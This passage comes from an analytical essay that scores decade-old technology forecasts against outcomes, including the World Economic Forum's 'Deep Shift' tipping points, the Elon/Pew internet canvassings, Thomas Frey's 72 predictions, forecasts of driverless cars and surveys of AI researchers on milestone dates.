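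Lessin's forecast of very high unemployment in 2020 is harder to score. American unemployment was about 3.5% at the end of 2019, rose to almost 15% in April 2020, and fell to 6.7% by December. Lessin had expected technology to cause the unemployment, but the pandemic caused it, so his forecast is still wrong as an effect claim, even though a scorer who looked only at the rate would have marked it correct. His forecast of very expensive energy became even more wrong when oil prices collapsed that spring.

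### Did continuity beat disruption?

In Lessin's list, all nine adoption claims that a leader, habit or trend would continue were right, compared with one of the six claims that something would be overturned. He also expected current conditions to last in unemployment and energy. Including those two predictions, nine of his eleven continuity claims were right, or 82%.

The gap between the two groups narrows if some claims are sorted or counted differently, but none of these changes closes it. Phones replacing cameras continued a trend for phone makers but was a disaster for camera makers, and subscriptions similarly hurt shops selling discs. Counting both as disruption raises that group's success rate from one in six to three in eight. Google's place in television could count as another success, since YouTube had passed Netflix on American television sets by early 2023, just inside the usual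 window. The three failures about openness come from a single belief and arguably should count as one.

The smaller sets of forecasts agree, though they provide limited evidence. *The Teenies* correctly predicted that "all things internet and mobile will continue to grow" but was wrong about graphics cards. On LessWrong, the health-spending projection was close, but the predicted end of the blockbuster did not happen.

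This is partly because continuity is easier to forecast. In any ten years, most leading firms survive and most new inventions fail. Like Caplan's bets, forecasts of continuity miss the few big changes, such as the rise of apps.

Lessin seems to have learned the lesson thoroughly. Slow Ventures' *My Predictions for the Next Decade*, his list for 2030, mostly predicts that incumbents will stay on top. It follows his new rule never to bet that something that doesn't yet exist will be in realistic use within ten years. It forecasts that self-driving cars will not be "meaningfully deployed" by 2030, beyond some low-volume demonstrations on specific routes. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

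## What technology insiders told two surveys about 2020 and 2025

Journalists who write about the future often report what experts expect instead of making their own forecasts. Two surveys between 2005 and 2015 collected such expectations. Elon University in North Carolina and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asked people who worked with the internet what 2020 would be like. The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, asked technology executives about 2025. These respondents knew far more about the technology than most magazine writers did, so their answers help show whether inside knowledge would have made popular forecasts more accurate.

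### The Elon and Pew canvassings

Elon and Pew asked about 2020 four times, in 2005–06, 2007–08, 2009–10 and 2011. They call the exercises canvassings rather than polls because the respondents selected themselves. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), Pew recruited people for the first one by emailing 550 internet leaders, asking bodies such as the Internet Society to pass an open invitation to their members, and encouraging everyone to forward it to colleagues.

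The 742 respondents aren't representative of internet experts in general. More than half had been online before 1993 (Anderson and Rainie, 2006), and people who adopt a technology that early may well overestimate how many others will want it.

In the first two canvassings, respondents agreed or disagreed with a single scenario. In the last two, they chose between two opposite scenarios, which the organisers called a "tension pair". One pair was based on a magazine article in which Nicholas Carr asked whether Google was making people stupid. Respondents could choose a scenario in which, by 2020, the internet had enhanced human intelligence and Carr was wrong, or one in which it had not and he was right.

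The votes are a poor record of what people expected, because the organisers mainly wanted written comments. Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV* explains that many respondents voted for one scenario and then wrote that both were likely to some degree, or that they would have preferred a third. Some voted for what they wanted. In 2009–10, 61% chose a future with few restrictions on the flow of information online, but many described this as a hope. The scenarios also combined several claims, and Anderson and Rainie found that people often agreed with one part and disagreed with another.

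### Eight predictions for 2020

At the end of 2020, Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) reviewed eight of the predictions. The one on virtual reality combines two scenarios, so the table has nine rows. The dates come from the original canvassings because the review's summary gives the wrong year for two predictions (on English and on institutions). The verdicts apply to the majority's answer and are not Elon's.

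| Scenario for 2020 | Years ahead | Experts' answer | Verdict on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 10–11 | 81% agreed | Cannot be judged |
| Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 10–11 | 72% agreed | Cannot be judged |
| Western technology firms must follow norms that protect citizens from their governments | 9 | 51% agreed | Wrong |
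| Social tolerance has advanced significantly, largely because of the internet | 12–13 | 56% disagreed | Right |
| Work and personal time have merged, and people are better off | 12–13 | 56% agreed | Partly right |
| Augmented reality and virtual worlds are popular | 12–13 | 55% agreed | Wrong |
| Virtual reality makes most people in technologically savvy communities more productive, and addicts many | 14–15 | 56% agreed | Wrong |
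| English displaces some other languages | 14–15 | 57% disagreed | Partly right |
| Anyone, anywhere can get a mobile connection at very low cost | 14–15 | 56% agreed | Partly right |

Only the first three are clearly ten-year forecasts. The three from 2007–08 are borderline, and the last three cover too long a period to count.

Elon's claim that many of the forecasts were "on the mark" seems generous. Elon calls the merging of work and personal time "indisputably true" because the pandemic had sent so many people home to work. But the scenario said that workers had *willingly* given up the boundary between the two and that this was a net positive for them. Many of the people who worked from home in 2020 did so because their offices had closed.

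The mobile forecast was correct about network coverage but not about price. About 93% of the world's people lived within range of a 3G or better signal, but only 53.6% used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, less than 600 miles away.

Elon concludes that neither scenario in the question about technology firms came about. In one, a Western telecoms company could not block protesters' internet access for an authoritarian government without heavy penalties elsewhere. In the other, Western firms earned significant income from censoring on behalf of such governments. Pew Research Center gives the original vote as 51% to 39%, though Elon's review gives the second figure as 34%.

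Most respondents expected other languages to remain widely used alongside English, and many did. The internet pioneer David Clark explained that it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. Yet 61% of websites used English in December 2020, while only about a quarter of internet users spoke it.

Nobody can say whether the internet had made people more intelligent by 2020, because the scenario included no way to measure it. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had taken the optimistic side against Carr, told Elon in 2020 that the argument had been about the wrong thing, because he and most of his colleagues had treated the internet as a source of information and "entirely missed" its effect on emotion.

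Cascio was one of nine respondents whom Elon interviewed again. Most of the nine had taken the side that proved closer to what happened, so the interviews make the canvassings look more accurate than they were. Some of the praise is also doubtful. The consultant Louis Nauges had forecast that most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second, anywhere and at any time, but typical mobile speeds in 2020 were a few per cent of that. Elon still says that he anticipated the spread of mobile connections well, and Nauges thinks his predictions were "reasonably accurate".

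### The scenarios that Elon did not review

The four canvassings contained 33 scenarios, and Elon reviewed nine of them. Some of the others were better forecasts. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet in a new survey* (2008) lists all eight scenarios from 2007–08. In that canvassing, strong agreement among experts was a fairly good sign that a scenario would prove accurate. The two with the most support were that engineers would improve the existing internet instead of replacing it (78% of experts) and that the mobile phone would be most people's main internet connection (77%). Both were broadly right. The scenarios with support between 55% and 64% did worse. In one of these, people would be "air-typing" in public on projected keyboards that only they could see.

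The 2011 canvassing was less reliable. Pew Research Center (2012) found that 65% of respondents expected most people to pay with smart devices by 2020, "nearly eliminating the need for cash or credit cards". This unusually clear prediction about adoption was wrong. In 2020, Americans still made most of their everyday payments with cards and cash, although phone payments had become normal in China.

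Reporters tended to make the answers sound firmer than they were. The Week's *Will smartphones replace cash and credit cards by 2020?* called the 65% a "consensus view" of more than a thousand experts. PBS NewsHour's *Will Google Make us Smarter?* (2010) said most experts believed the internet was already making people smarter, though its headline mentioned caveats. Live Science wrote that Pew had "hand-picked" 895 experts, but only 371 were long-standing participants. The other 524 had come through other experts or through their association with Pew. eWeek was more careful, reporting that 81% of the long-standing participants and 76% of the whole group disagreed with Carr.

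### The 21 tipping points of "Deep Shift"

The World Economic Forum's survey is much easier to score. In March 2015 one of the forum's expert councils listed 21 "tipping points", each with a threshold, such as 10% of cars or the first product of its kind. *Deep Shift* (2015) reports 816 responses from executives and experts in information technology. Respondents could choose dates from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answer "never". The council's chair, Victoria Espinel, also ran a trade association for software companies.

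Eight of the tipping points are existence claims and thirteen are adoption claims. None is an effect claim, although the council listed possible benefits and harms under most of the tipping points.

The Forum did not make the verdicts below. Official worldwide figures exist for internet use but for few of the other items. Most of the remaining figures are rounded industry estimates, which are accurate enough to judge forecasts that missed by a factor of ten or more. "No credit" means that, on a plain reading, the predicted change had already happened by 2015.

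| Tipping point | Kind | Expected by 2025 | Situation at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear internet-connected clothes | Adoption | 91.2% | Far below 1% | Wrong |
| 90% have free, unlimited storage | Adoption | 91.0% | Only 74% are online, and free plans have limits | Wrong |
| 1 trillion connected sensors | Adoption | 89.2% | About 20 billion connected devices; nobody counts sensors | Cannot be judged |
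| First robotic pharmacist in the US | Existence | 86.5% | A California hospital had robots preparing doses in 2011 | No credit |
| 10% of reading glasses connected | Adoption | 85.5% | Several million smart glasses sold a year, for billions of wearers | Wrong |
| 80% have a digital presence | Adoption | 84.4% | 74% are online | Wrong |
| First 3D-printed car in production | Existence | 84.1% | Small makers use large printed parts | Partly right |
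| First government replaces its census with big data | Existence | 82.9% | Denmark has used administrative registers since 1981 | No credit |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | Existence | 81.7% | None | Wrong |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | Adoption | 81.1% | The whole 3D printing industry is about 0.1% of manufacturing | Wrong |
| 90% use smartphones | Adoption | 80.7% | Roughly 60% | Wrong |
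| 90% have regular internet access | Adoption | 78.8% | 74% | Wrong |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | Adoption | 78.2% | About 0.001% | Wrong |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | Existence | 76.4% | None | Wrong |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | Adoption | 75.4% | Many auditors use AI, but people sign the audits | Cannot be judged |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | Existence | 73.1% | Ohio accepted bitcoin for business taxes in 2018 | Right |
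| Appliances and devices take over half of home internet traffic | Adoption | 69.9% | Video takes most of it | Wrong |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | Adoption | 67.2% | Private cars far ahead | Wrong |
| First city of over 50,000 with no traffic lights | Existence | 63.7% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had none | No credit |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | Adoption | 57.9% | About 2.5% | Wrong |
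| First AI on a company board | Existence | 45.2% | A Kazakh state fund gave an AI system a board vote in 2025 | Right |

Two of the 21 items are hits, and both depend on a fairly loose reading. Excluding the five items that get no credit or can't be judged, the hit rate is 2 of 16, or 13%.

The usual 30% window for a ten-year forecast stays open until 2028, so a few verdicts could still change. The most likely to change is the verdict on the forecast that 80% of people would have a digital presence. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, puts the share of people online at 74%, up from 71% a year earlier. At that pace the share would reach 80% in 2027. ITU (2025) also raised its estimate for 2024 from 5.5 billion people to 5.8 billion, and a revision of the same size would lift the 2025 share to about 78%.

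None of the thirteen adoption claims is a hit, and eleven are clear misses. Only two of the existence claims are clear misses, the implantable phone and the printed liver. Yet respondents were slightly more confident about adoption. On average, 79% agreed with an adoption claim and 74% with an existence claim. They seem to have assumed that a technology would spread easily once it existed.

Many of the respondents may have been judging by the places where they lived. ITU reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, so the forecast of 90% came true there, but only 23% of people in low-income countries do. The world figure was 43% when *Deep Shift* itself said that three-quarters of the world would have regular access "in only a few years", and reaching that level took about ten years.

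At least one popular writer disagreed with most of the dates at the time. In *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology*, Sammartino complained that they were based on what technology could do, with too little attention to social and economic incentives. That criticism fits several of the failed predictions. Storage kept getting cheaper, but Google still ended its free unlimited photo storage in 2021, because a company has little reason to give away unlimited storage. Sharing a car was technically easy by 2015, but most owners kept driving their own. The printed liver is an exception, since many patients would want one but nobody can make it.

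### Connected clothing and driverless cars

The forecast with the most support was that 10% of people would wear clothes connected to the internet. ITU counts 6 billion internet users, or 74% of the world's population, so 10% of the population is about 810 million people. If a connected garment lasts three years, manufacturers would have to sell 270 million a year to supply that many people, but they sell a few million at most.

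A generous scorer might count watches, because the council's discussion of this item is mostly about smartwatches and wristbands. Manufacturers sell roughly 200 million of those a year. If people wear each one for three years, about 600 million are in use, enough for 7% of the world's population. The forecast still fails unless the average owner wears the same device for a little over four years. *Deep Shift* also quotes the research firm Gartner's forecast that annual sales of watches and bands would reach 514 million within five years, but they have not reached half of that.

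The driverless-car forecast was off by a much larger factor. Americans have about 290 million cars and light trucks, so the forecast 10% would be 29 million. Waymo, the country's largest driverless-taxi operator, had around 2,500 taxis at the end of 2025. Counting only those, about one car in 116,000 was driverless. Many more cars could steer themselves but needed a driver who was paying attention.

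Respondents could have spotted the problem with this forecast in 2015 without knowing anything about artificial intelligence. Americans buy about 16 million new cars a year, which is 5.5% of the total on the road. Even if every new car had been driverless from January 2024, only 11% of cars on the road would have been driverless by the end of 2025. If the driverless share of new cars had instead risen by the same amount every year from zero in 2015, it would have had to reach about a third in 2025 for 29 million driverless cars, or 10% of the total, to be on the road by the end of that year. Nobody was selling such a car when the survey took place, yet 78% of respondents thought driverless cars would reach 10% of the total in time, and only 1% answered "never", the lowest figure for any of the 21 items. The technology then took longer than its developers expected.

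### Eight arguable verdicts

The total depends on eight items whose wording allows more than one verdict.

The robotic pharmacist is probably the least clear of these predictions. The University of California, San Francisco opened a hospital pharmacy in 2011 in which robots picked and packaged the doses. If that counts, the prediction had already come true four years before the survey, and some respondents may have ticked "it has already happened", an answer the World Economic Forum counted in its 86.5% figure for support. If a robotic pharmacist has to advise patients and take legal responsibility for prescriptions, America still has none. The level of support is also unclear, because *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), the Forum's press release for the survey, gives it as 75%.

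The blockchain tax forecast counts as a hit because businesses in Ohio could pay state taxes in bitcoin from November 2018. But a payment company converted the bitcoin to dollars before the state received it, hardly any businesses used the service, and Ohio suspended it within a year. The council had also imagined a small tax built into the blockchain itself and collected on every transaction, and the forecast is wrong if read that way.

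Whether the prediction about audits came true depends on what "performed" means. Large accounting firms now use AI to search ledgers for odd entries, and such software may well have played some part in 30% of corporate audits by 2025. But AI does not carry out the whole audit, since a human auditor still signs the opinion and is responsible for it.

The forecast that an AI system would sit on a company board came true only if having a vote counts as having a seat. Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh fund, gave its system a vote, but in most countries the law requires a director to be a person. A Hong Kong investment firm had already announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board, apparently in part for the publicity. A scorer who accepts that announcement should give the forecast no credit, because the event would have happened before the forecast was made.

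One of the remaining four predictions depends on whether administrative registers count as "big data". Thimphu has no traffic lights, but police officers direct the cars by hand, which is unlikely to be what the council meant by a smart city. A trillion sensors would require an average of about 50 per connected device; a car can have more than that, but a light bulb has far fewer. The prediction about a printed car depends on how much of the car must be printed, and Local Motors had already printed most of a drivable car in 2014.

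The forecasters score eight hits out of 21 if all eight are read in their favour, or none if all are read strictly. The favourable reading requires counting a hospital robot as a pharmacist and Bhutan's traffic police as a smart city.

### Why a share of respondents is not a probability

The 21 shares average 77%. If they were probabilities, about 16 of the tipping points should have occurred by 2025 (0.77 × 21 = 16.2). The actual number was two, or eight on the loosest reading.

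The share of respondents who expected a shift by 2025 measures how many agreed, not how sure they were, although the Forum's press release describes the survey as a snapshot of "how likely" each technology is to reach its tipping point in a given year. If all 816 respondents thought a shift had a 60% chance of happening by 2025 and were asked for a date, they would all choose one within ten years, and the share would be 100%. A group of very confident people who disagreed with each other could produce a share of 50%.

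The shares set limits on what the respondents believed. If everyone who chose a date up to 2025 thought the event at least 50% likely by then, and everyone who chose a later date or "never" thought it at most 50% likely, a 77% share implies an average probability between 39% (0.77 × 0.5) and 89% (0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5). That range corresponds to between about eight and nearly nineteen hits. Even the lower figure matches the outcome only if every arguable item counts as a hit.

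Another way to avoid the problem is to treat each item as a majority vote. A majority expected each of the 21 tipping points by 2025, except the AI on a company board. Of the 16 items with a verdict, the majority was right about one, the blockchain tax. The 15 it got wrong include the AI on a company board, which did happen by 2025.

Readers who took the shares as odds would have been badly misled. Scored that way, the 16 items have a Brier score of 0.58. Counting all eight arguable items as hits lowers the score to 0.42 across the 21 items. Both scores are worse than the 0.33 for *Future Stuff* and the 0.25 from giving every item a 50% chance.

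The forecasts about storage, digital presence, smartphones and internet access all missed for the same reason. They could come true only if many more people were online than the 74% who were. If those four misses are counted as one, the total is two hits out of 13. The 816 answers are not fully independent either, because people in the same industry read the same news and go to the same conferences.

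### The missing "never" answers

The Forum also published a timeline with an average date for each tipping point, from 2018 for free storage to 2027 for 10% of world GDP on the blockchain. It left everyone who had answered "never" out of these averages, as it explained in the methodology and an appendix.

Leaving out the "never" answers matters most for the AI on a company board, which 30.5% of respondents thought would never happen. The other 69.5% gave an average date of 2026, eleven years after the survey. The council considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number of years, such as 50, but rejected this as unsound. If we use 50 only to see the effect, the average becomes 0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50, or about 23 years, and the date moves to 2038. For the blockchain's share of GDP, where 20.4% said "never", the date moves from 2027 to about 2035. The date for driverless cars hardly changes,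 because only 1% said "never".

The council was right that any number assigned to a "never" answer is arbitrary. A median, the date by which half of all respondents expected the event, would have included those answers without needing such a number. It would also have shown how optimistic the typical respondent was. The published average for driverless cars is 2026, but 78% of respondents expected them by 2025, so a minority with much later dates must have made the average later. The median would have been 2025 or earlier for every tipping point except the AI on a company board.

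## Forecasts from 2015 and 2016, checked in 2025 and 2026

Around the time the World Economic Forum's executives were predicting dates for connected clothes and driverless cars, other people made forecasts that can now also be checked. In August 2016 the futurist Thomas Frey published a list of things that would be common in ten years. Programmers on Hacker News argued about the future of technologies in the news, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) estimated when machines would match people at particular tasks. Forecasts of driverless cars were years too early, while the AI researchers' estimates for mathematics were decades too late.

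### Thomas Frey's 72 things

*72 stunning things in the future that will be common* (Frey, 2016) ranges from driverless taxis to shoes that come when their owner calls them. The full title continues "ten years from now that don't exist today", so each entry contains two claims, that the thing did not exist in 2016 and that it would be common by 2026. ColoradoBiz, a regional business magazine, reprinted the list.

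In *A decade-old list, graded in real time* (2026), Frey discusses 40 of his own 72 forecasts. He treats 24 as hits, 11 as partial hits and five as misses, which gives a hit rate of 60%. The 32 he doesn't mention include some of his boldest, such as hypersonic airliners, water bottles that fill themselves from the air, and full-body scanners in most pharmacies. None of those three is common.

The table rescores all 24 hits Frey claimed. A thing counts as common if the people it is meant for would not be surprised to come across it. Predictions of things that were already common in 2016 get no credit.

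| Forecast for 2026 | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual tours of homes for sale | Routine, though mostly on ordinary screens | Right |
| Video check-ups without an appointment | Routine since the pandemic | Right |
| Legal documents and reports written by AI | Routine | Right |
| Hackers who use AI | Routine | Right |
| Wireless internet everywhere | Satellites cover nearly the whole planet | Right |
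| Therapy in virtual reality (VR) | Some hospitals and clinics | Partly right |
| Fireworks dropped from drones | Some large shows | Partly right |
| Drones that scare birds off crops | On sale, but most farms have none | Partly right |
| Drones that watch livestock | On sale, but most farms have none | Partly right |
| Artificial limbs controlled by AI | On sale, but most users have simpler ones | Partly right |
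| Menus chosen by AI | Chatbots plan meals at home; restaurants seldom offer it | Partly right |
| A privacy bill of rights | Europe passed its law before Frey's list; the US has no national one | Partly right |
| Theme park rides with VR | A novelty, as in 2016 | Wrong |
| Live sport in VR | Available, but few people watch | Wrong |
| Drones with projectors that perform comedy | Drone light shows instead | Wrong |
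| Swallowed sensors for a daily health scan | Rare | Wrong |
| Real-time blood scanners | Wearable monitors track glucose only | Wrong |
| Bestselling biographies written by AI | No well-known example | Wrong |
| Payment by fingerprint plus PIN | People normally use one or the other | Wrong |
| Robotic bricklayers | A few in use | Wrong |
| Drone racing through VR headsets | Already an organised sport in 2016 | No credit |
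| Films chosen by AI | Netflix already did this | No credit |
| Music chosen by AI | Pandora already did this | No credit |
| All-round cameras at most big-city junctions | Nobody has a worldwide count | Cannot be judged |

Five of the 20 entries with a verdict are hits, or 25%. Frey counted all 20 as hits. Including the 16 entries that Frey himself marked partial or missed lowers the rate to five in 36, or 14%, compared with his 60%. A more lenient count that treated the "partly right" entries among the 24 as hits would give 12 in 36. Some of the misses may also come true before the usual window closes in 2029.

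Most of the gap arises because Frey predicted that these things would be "common" but graded them on whether they existed. He counts the bricklayers because they are "operational" and the swallowed sensors because "early commercial versions exist". Even if he had predicted only that these things would exist, he would deserve little credit, because several of them already existed when he wrote the list. Basketball fans could watch a live game in VR in 2015, and therapists had been treating phobias with VR since the 1990s. Netflix and Pandora even appear in the list's introduction, among the apps people were already using.

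He also replaces some forecasts with easier ones. He changes the flying comedians to "drone use in entertainment" and the biographies to "best-selling books", and for the swallowed sensors he cites glucose monitors as evidence, though people wear those on their skin.

Frey judges his forecast of crash-proof cars more harshly. The New York Times Magazine had made the same forecast 16 years before him. He said Volvo had promised such cars before 2020, but Volvo's aim was that nobody would be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020, which doesn't require a car that can't crash. Frey accepts that nobody has built a crash-proof car and gives himself partial credit for collision-avoidance systems.

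He calls his AI forecasts "right but timid". He expected AI to write documents and recommend films, but not to write computer code, produce realistic images or hold long conversations.

### Hacker News, graded by a language model

Some Hacker News users made predictions in their comments on the news, rather than in lists. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, came across the forum's front page from ten years earlier and began judging the comments in his head. He then pasted one discussion into ChatGPT. Karpathy (2025) reports in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* that ChatGPT's analysis was better and much more detailed than his own.

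He then did the same for all of December 2015. His program downloaded each day's 30 front-page articles with their comments, 930 threads in all, and sent each thread to GPT-5.1 Thinking with the same instructions. The model had to summarise the discussion, describe what happened afterwards, pick the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual users, with examples from A+ to F. The program then ranked users by their average grade. The run took about an hour and cost $58, about six cents a thread. Karpathy (2025) rounds this to $60 in *HN Time Capsule*, where he published the results.

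The method covers every front-page thread in a month chosen in advance, so nobody could pick out the famous hits and misses, which is a large advantage over most of the reviews in earlier sections. The threads include discussions of the launch of OpenAI and the early troubles of the blood-testing company Theranos.

But the grades can't be turned into a hit rate, because they were given to users rather than to individual forecasts. A user could earn an A for sensibly doubting a start-up without making a dated prediction, and a correct guess about the following spring could count as much as one about 2025.

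The instructions also lack fixed criteria. They tell the model to grade people "considering what happened", but don't define a prediction, explain what separates an A from a B, or adjust for difficulty. They ask for a most prescient and a most wrong comment in every thread, even if nobody in it predicted anything. The model decides whom to grade and can see the usernames. One of the top-ranked users is moxie, the name used by a well-known cryptographer who co-founded the messaging service Signal. A model that recognises the name might grade that user more generously.

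Karpathy spent a few hours reading the results and found them interesting, but he doesn't report comparing them with human graders' scores. Such a comparison matters because the two groups of volunteers who scored Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 disagreed even though they worked from the same fixed list.

Most of these faults would be cheap to fix at six cents a thread. Karpathy could hide the usernames, define the verdicts, and run everything three times for under $200 to see how often the model gives the same verdict. Paying people to grade a hundred threads would cost more, but until somebody does that, the ranking works best as a guide to old discussions worth reading.

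### Driverless cars

Driverless cars were probably the most popular subject of forecasts in this period. In 2015 the Guardian predicted in a headline that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In 2016 Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, though its definition included cars that needed some help from a driver. These forecasts covered only four or five years, as did many by carmakers. Ford, for example, expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. In early 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, and Brooks (2023) put the actual number at "solidly zero".

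Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017, and updates it every January. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 18 of the 20 predicted dates had passed by the end of 2025, and none of the predictions had come true, even late.

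The companies spent heavily before giving up. Ford and Volkswagen invested $3.6 billion in their joint venture, Argo, before closing it. General Motors shut down its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. By the end of 2022, Toyota's chief executive was referring to the "fully autonomous cars that we were all supposed to be driving by now".

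Brooks's count of zero may be too strict. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in Chandler, Arizona, in 2019, and by the end of 2025 it operated in five cities. Brooks argues that in 2017 a self-driving car meant one that a family could buy and send anywhere, and that the companies have since changed the meaning to a taxi service. He also points out that Waymo's cars need help from remote staff when they get stuck. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and so many cars requested help at once that they blocked junctions.

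His first objection is fair, especially since most of the executives were making promises about their own companies' cars. The second is weaker than it was. Brooks wrote that the cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator figures showing that from July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and made 161,824 stops for remote assistance. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four per hundred rides. The count may leave out help that staff give to moving cars, but it is far lower than one every few miles.

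The strict definition also helps one of Brooks's own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he did not mark the prediction wrong, citing the continued involvement of humans and the cars' more limited choice of stopping places compared with human drivers.

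Waymo grew quickly in 2026. Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counted 14 cities in September, and Herger (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) counted 15 metropolitan areas in October, with 4,000 to 4,500 cars. About half of the cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Bloomberg had earlier estimated there were more than 1,200 and more than 900, respectively (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Passengers in California took 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

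Even so, 4,000 Waymos are only about one in 72,500 American cars and light trucks. Frey forecast that some companies would own "millions of driverless cars", and he gives himself partial credit, although "millions" means at least two million, which is 500 times the size of the largest American fleet. Stumpf (2026) relays a report of Waymo's plans in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, but a fleet of that size would still be only a hundredth of two million.

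It is also unclear whether Waymo's business is profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, though the division includes other businesses. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

Brooks's forecasts for cars have held up better than the executives', partly because he usually predicted that something would not happen before a certain year. Such forecasts are safe, and they also served the bettor Bryan Caplan well. Brooks still took a risk in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) by declaring eighteen months early that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and thought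 it could hardly multiply by five in 2027. Waymo instead tripled to 15 cities, so it would need to grow only a little faster in 2027 than it did in 2026 to reach 50. Brooks will probably still be right, because Waymo is preparing to enter about a dozen more cities, and it would need 35.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. For each milestone, they asked a random group of at least 24 respondents to estimate when it would become feasible, so most of the answers are existence claims.

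For half of the questions, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached, and for the rest they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the median date. If the group was well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after.

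| Milestone | Even odds by | Outcome | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not by January 2026 | At least +4 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | About −1 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | −3 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | −3 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |
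| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | −25 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 | −33 |

The ten-year forecasts were good. The translation forecast was almost exactly right about the date, if one accepts that language models had reached the level of a fluent amateur in most major languages by about 2023. That year OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top mark in an American history exam for advanced high-school students, which includes essays. Under the usual window, the truck-driving forecast would still count as correct if it came true by about 2030. Aurora, an American company, began driverless deliveries on a Texas motorway in 2025, but deliveries on a few routes don't show that a machine can do the whole job more cheaply.

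The two mathematics forecasts looked much further ahead, and both gave dates that were far too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. Results in research mathematics followed within a year. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, though a mathematician who had been working on it disputes the credit. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Anthropic's Claude settled that problem in December. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional spaces and had been open for decades.

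Strictly, the milestone also required the AI to choose which theorems to prove, and both of these questions came from people. But the respondents can't have thought a famous open problem would be easier than an ordinary publishable theorem.

A median forecast of 2059 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. The same researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. If their curve for mathematics had a similar shape, they gave a little over a one in ten chance of success by 2026. One success at those odds would be only weak evidence against the forecasts. Two would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but a system good enough for research is likely to do well in competitions too.

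A later survey by the same group provides better evidence. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in late 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Yet the researchers still thought AI was 22 years from proving publishable theorems and 27 years from solving long-standing problems such as the Clay Institute's. OpenAI solved one such long-standing problem less than three years after the survey.

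Some popular forecasters did better on language. Balakrishnan (2025), in *It’s 2025, where’s my flying car?*, recalls a May 2015 forecast by Peter Diamandis, who runs the XPRIZE competitions and had an interest in sounding optimistic. Diamandis expected the Siri of the next decade to resemble J.A.R.V.I.S., the talking computer in the *Iron Man* films. Balakrishnan thinks chatbots have come pretty close.

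### Why cars were late and mathematics was early

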